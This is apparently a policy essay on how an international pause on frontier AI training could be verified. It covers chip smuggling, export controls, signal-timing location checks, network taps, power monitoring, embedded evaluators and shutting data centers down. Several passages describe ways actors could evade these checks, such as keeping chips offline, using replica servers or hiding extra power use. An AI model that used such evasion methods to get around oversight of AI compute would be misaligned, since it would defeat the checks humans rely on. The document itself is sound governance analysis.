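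Other changes would favor the smugglers. A ban would make chips scarce and more valuable, and a government that expected ASI to give it lasting power would pay far more for them than a chatbot company would. It could also use diplomats and intelligence officers to smuggle chips in. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips now go through dealers, who have to be visible enough for customers to find them. A government collecting chips for its own secret project would not need to advertise, so the detection rate could be much lower than the 25 percent Epoch AI assumes.

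Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, more than twice the top of the range that *AI 2040* expects China could divert under its plan. But the plan assumes inspectors on both sides, and today there are almost none on the Chinese side. Because the smuggling record comes from a case where the receiving country does not help, it is a better guide to a government that cheats than to one that cooperates.

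### Countries that refuse to join, and criminal groups

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with countries outside the agreement mainly by cutting off their chip supply, with sabotage or attack as a last resort.

US export controls suggest that under a partial embargo, chips will still reach the target through nearby countries. When the United States blocked chip sales to China, Southeast Asia became a transit route, and the US government had to extend its licensing rules to more countries. If a few large countries stayed out of a moratorium, they could likewise get chips through any member with weak customs or corrupt officials. The ban would also have to cover remote use, or a company in a non-member country could rent chips in a member's data center.

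A country that could make its own chips would be much harder to stop. China is the clearest example, and the draft depends on its membership. Chinese companies already produce AI chips, and by Epoch AI's central estimate about two-thirds of the country's AI computing power came from domestic production and legal imports. An embargo would slow such a country's AI research but could not stop it.

Cutting off supply would hurt countries that only want AI for hospitals or schools, and resentment might keep them outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest changing today's export controls so that suppliers could sell chips to more countries if they could check how buyers used them, instead of refusing whole countries. The same approach could work for this agreement. Countries outside it would have to accept monitoring to get chips, and most could not make comparable ones themselves. This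 would only be safe once the monitoring worked.

Criminal groups would have fewer options than a state but could probably buy more than 16 chips. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies bought 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If those 2,000 chips were H100s, they would have cost about $60 million at 2025 prices, and perhaps twice that on the gray market. A training run using all of them would pass the draft's limit in about six days.

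A gang that passed that limit would still not have superintelligence. It would also need skilled researchers and a few megawatts of power, and most criminals have easier ways to make money. They would be more likely to supply chips to a government's secret project, and investigators could pursue them for smuggling before anyone began training a model.

### Checking where chips are

The US Chip Security Act would make exporters verify the location of AI chips and would require a way to detect whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) says that by December 8 the House's annual defense bill included the act and two other bills on chip exports, and that Bloomberg reported Congress was on track to pass them within days.

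In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three Georgetown University researchers who compared ways to track AI chips. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS. Only physical inspection and timing the signals between chips and trusted servers met their standards for accuracy, security and reliability. Scher and Thiergart had also proposed the timing method.

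The timing method works because nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so inspectors would need servers fairly close to each data center. An owner can delay the response to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key.

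The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timing checks always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how smugglers would behave. Feldgoise also says the timing method has serious limitations and would keep inspections as a supplement. A covert project could keep its chips offline. Inspectors would then know that the chips weren't responding, but not where they were or whether they were just broken.

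The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's technical staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers, but it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

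The bill may not lead to location tracking, because the version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice because owners could hide chips before a scheduled visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged use of replica servers supports the point, since the conspirators apparently knew when to have them ready.

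Even perfect location tracking would not reveal what a chip was doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking isn't feasible at scale. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to notice missing chips, but inspectors would indeed need other equipment to check how owners use declared chips.

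### Equipment for checking declared chips

Baker and colleagues divide this task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work their owner reported, and that they did no other work. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had neglected the equivalent of the second task, which was to check for undeclared activity.

One way to check reported work is to repeat some of it. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between chips. The owner declares the model, code and data, and a separate computer that both sides trust repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results with the copied data. The results may not match exactly, because AI chips can produce slightly different answers to the same calculation. The test has to tolerate these differences without leaving room to hide a forbidden training run.

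Engineers have started to build verification equipment. The hardware company Amodo is making a pilot system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

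This is real hardware, which most proposals lack, and letting the attackers control the test makes flattering results less likely. But Amodo's account gives no measurements of how often the equipment misses a violation, how often it raises a false alarm or how much it slows the chips. The owners in both projects also want the test to succeed, whereas a hostile government would have physical control of the building and years to look for weaknesses.

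Power meters and other sensors could help confirm that there was no unreported work. If inspectors know how much electricity the declared work should take, any extra use is suspicious. Baker and colleagues list predicting normal power use as an unsolved problem, and small errors matter in a large data center. If the prediction for a site with 100,000 H100s could be off by 5 percent, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would reach the draft's training limit in about two and a half days.

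Security features inside the chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error, since they can directly log what a chip does. Some are already common because companies use them to protect customers' data. However, each government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or tampered with, and insecure chips already in use might need replacing. By contrast, engineers could add some network taps and sensors to existing hardware.

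All three methods were designed for large operations, with thousands of chips running for months, but the draft moratorium would also require monitoring far smaller clusters. A system affordable for one giant data center might be far too expensive for thousands of small ones. It might be simpler to move their chips to larger sites or shut them down.

The designers also want to protect the owner's secrets. Rivals often refuse inspections that reveal too much. Amodo would have the two sides agree on a short list of claims for outsiders to check, such as "this compute is running existing models and not training new ones". Model parameters and customer data would stay hidden.

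### Embedded evaluators

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's access. This would require no new hardware, and the evaluators could read internal documents, question staff and ask them to explain discrepancies in the records.

METR's study of Anthropic showed that such evaluators can correct a company's public account of its own work, but it did not test whether a company could hide a forbidden project from them. In a more useful trial, a company would secretly run a harmless project that broke agreed rules, to test whether and how quickly the evaluators found it. Companies could do this now, and repeating it with different teams would begin to produce the detection rates that Amodo's account lacks.

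Evaluators could also notice things that equipment would miss, and vice versa. An evaluator could notice that a team had stopped discussing its work but might not know which chips it was using. A network tap could detect unexplained activity but would not show who had ordered it.

### Whether the tools can be ready in time

There is no shortage of designs. The contributors to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) come from more than 20 institutions, but Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes only a small group of engineers working on the technology. The published timetables are short for simple measures and vague for difficult ones:

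| Measure | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar |
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | Up to one year after the law passes | Chip Security Act, March 2026 version |
| Network taps, sensors and on-chip features | No date, substantial research needed | Baker and colleagues |

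The second row comes from Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to enforcing American export controls. The timetables don't conflict, because they are for different jobs. A government could have a decent system for tracking exports within a year and still be unable to tell whether a rival's declared data center was training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

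The most common objection is that AI will advance faster than anyone can build this system. Anthropic itself raised this objection in a June report, which Goldstein (2026) cites in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations). The company wrote that earlier arms control took decades to develop the necessary infrastructure and trust, and added, "We don't have that long." It also said that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. Goldstein thinks Anthropic understated the difficulty, because China is unlikely to cooperate while it is trying to catch up.

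Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in the year that the Chip Security Act allows, and more than 500-fold in three years. Longer tasks do not translate directly into danger, but if the trend continues, equipment designed for today's AI research could be out of date before inspectors install it.

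Some of the decades that Anthropic mentions were spent on politics rather than engineering. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they did not ratify it until 1990. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, and Amodo cites this joint experiment as a model. American and Chinese engineers could start testing AI verification equipment together before their governments had agreed on any limits. nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, accepts that better verification alone probably won't persuade governments to slow down, but argues that having it ready could be decisive if they later became frightened.

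Governments would not have to wait for any of this equipment if they were willing to switch the chips off. A powered-down data center uses almost no electricity and gives off almost no heat, so meters, satellites and visiting inspectors could all confirm that it was idle. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way. Data centers could start up again once the more precise tools were ready. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot establish how they are being used.

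This is a good answer to the claim that verification would come too late, at least for large declared sites, and it gives chip owners a strong reason to pay for better equipment. But it would be very expensive, because the same chips run existing AI services that a moratorium is supposed to permit. Owners could keep some of these services running by leaving a small share of the chips switched on and closely supervised, which would also give engineers a manageable number to monitor first.

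The parties would need to shut down their data centers at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no AI company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Governments would have the same worry. The parties could reduce that worry by shutting down matching groups of data centers in stages, with inspectors confirming each stage before the next began. They would also need seals and cameras to keep idle chips from leaving the building. North Korea's removal of the IAEA's seals in 2002 shows that seals can't stop a government from restarting, but they did make the restart obvious. An owner could turn a data center back on within hours, so other governments would have to decide beforehand how to respond.
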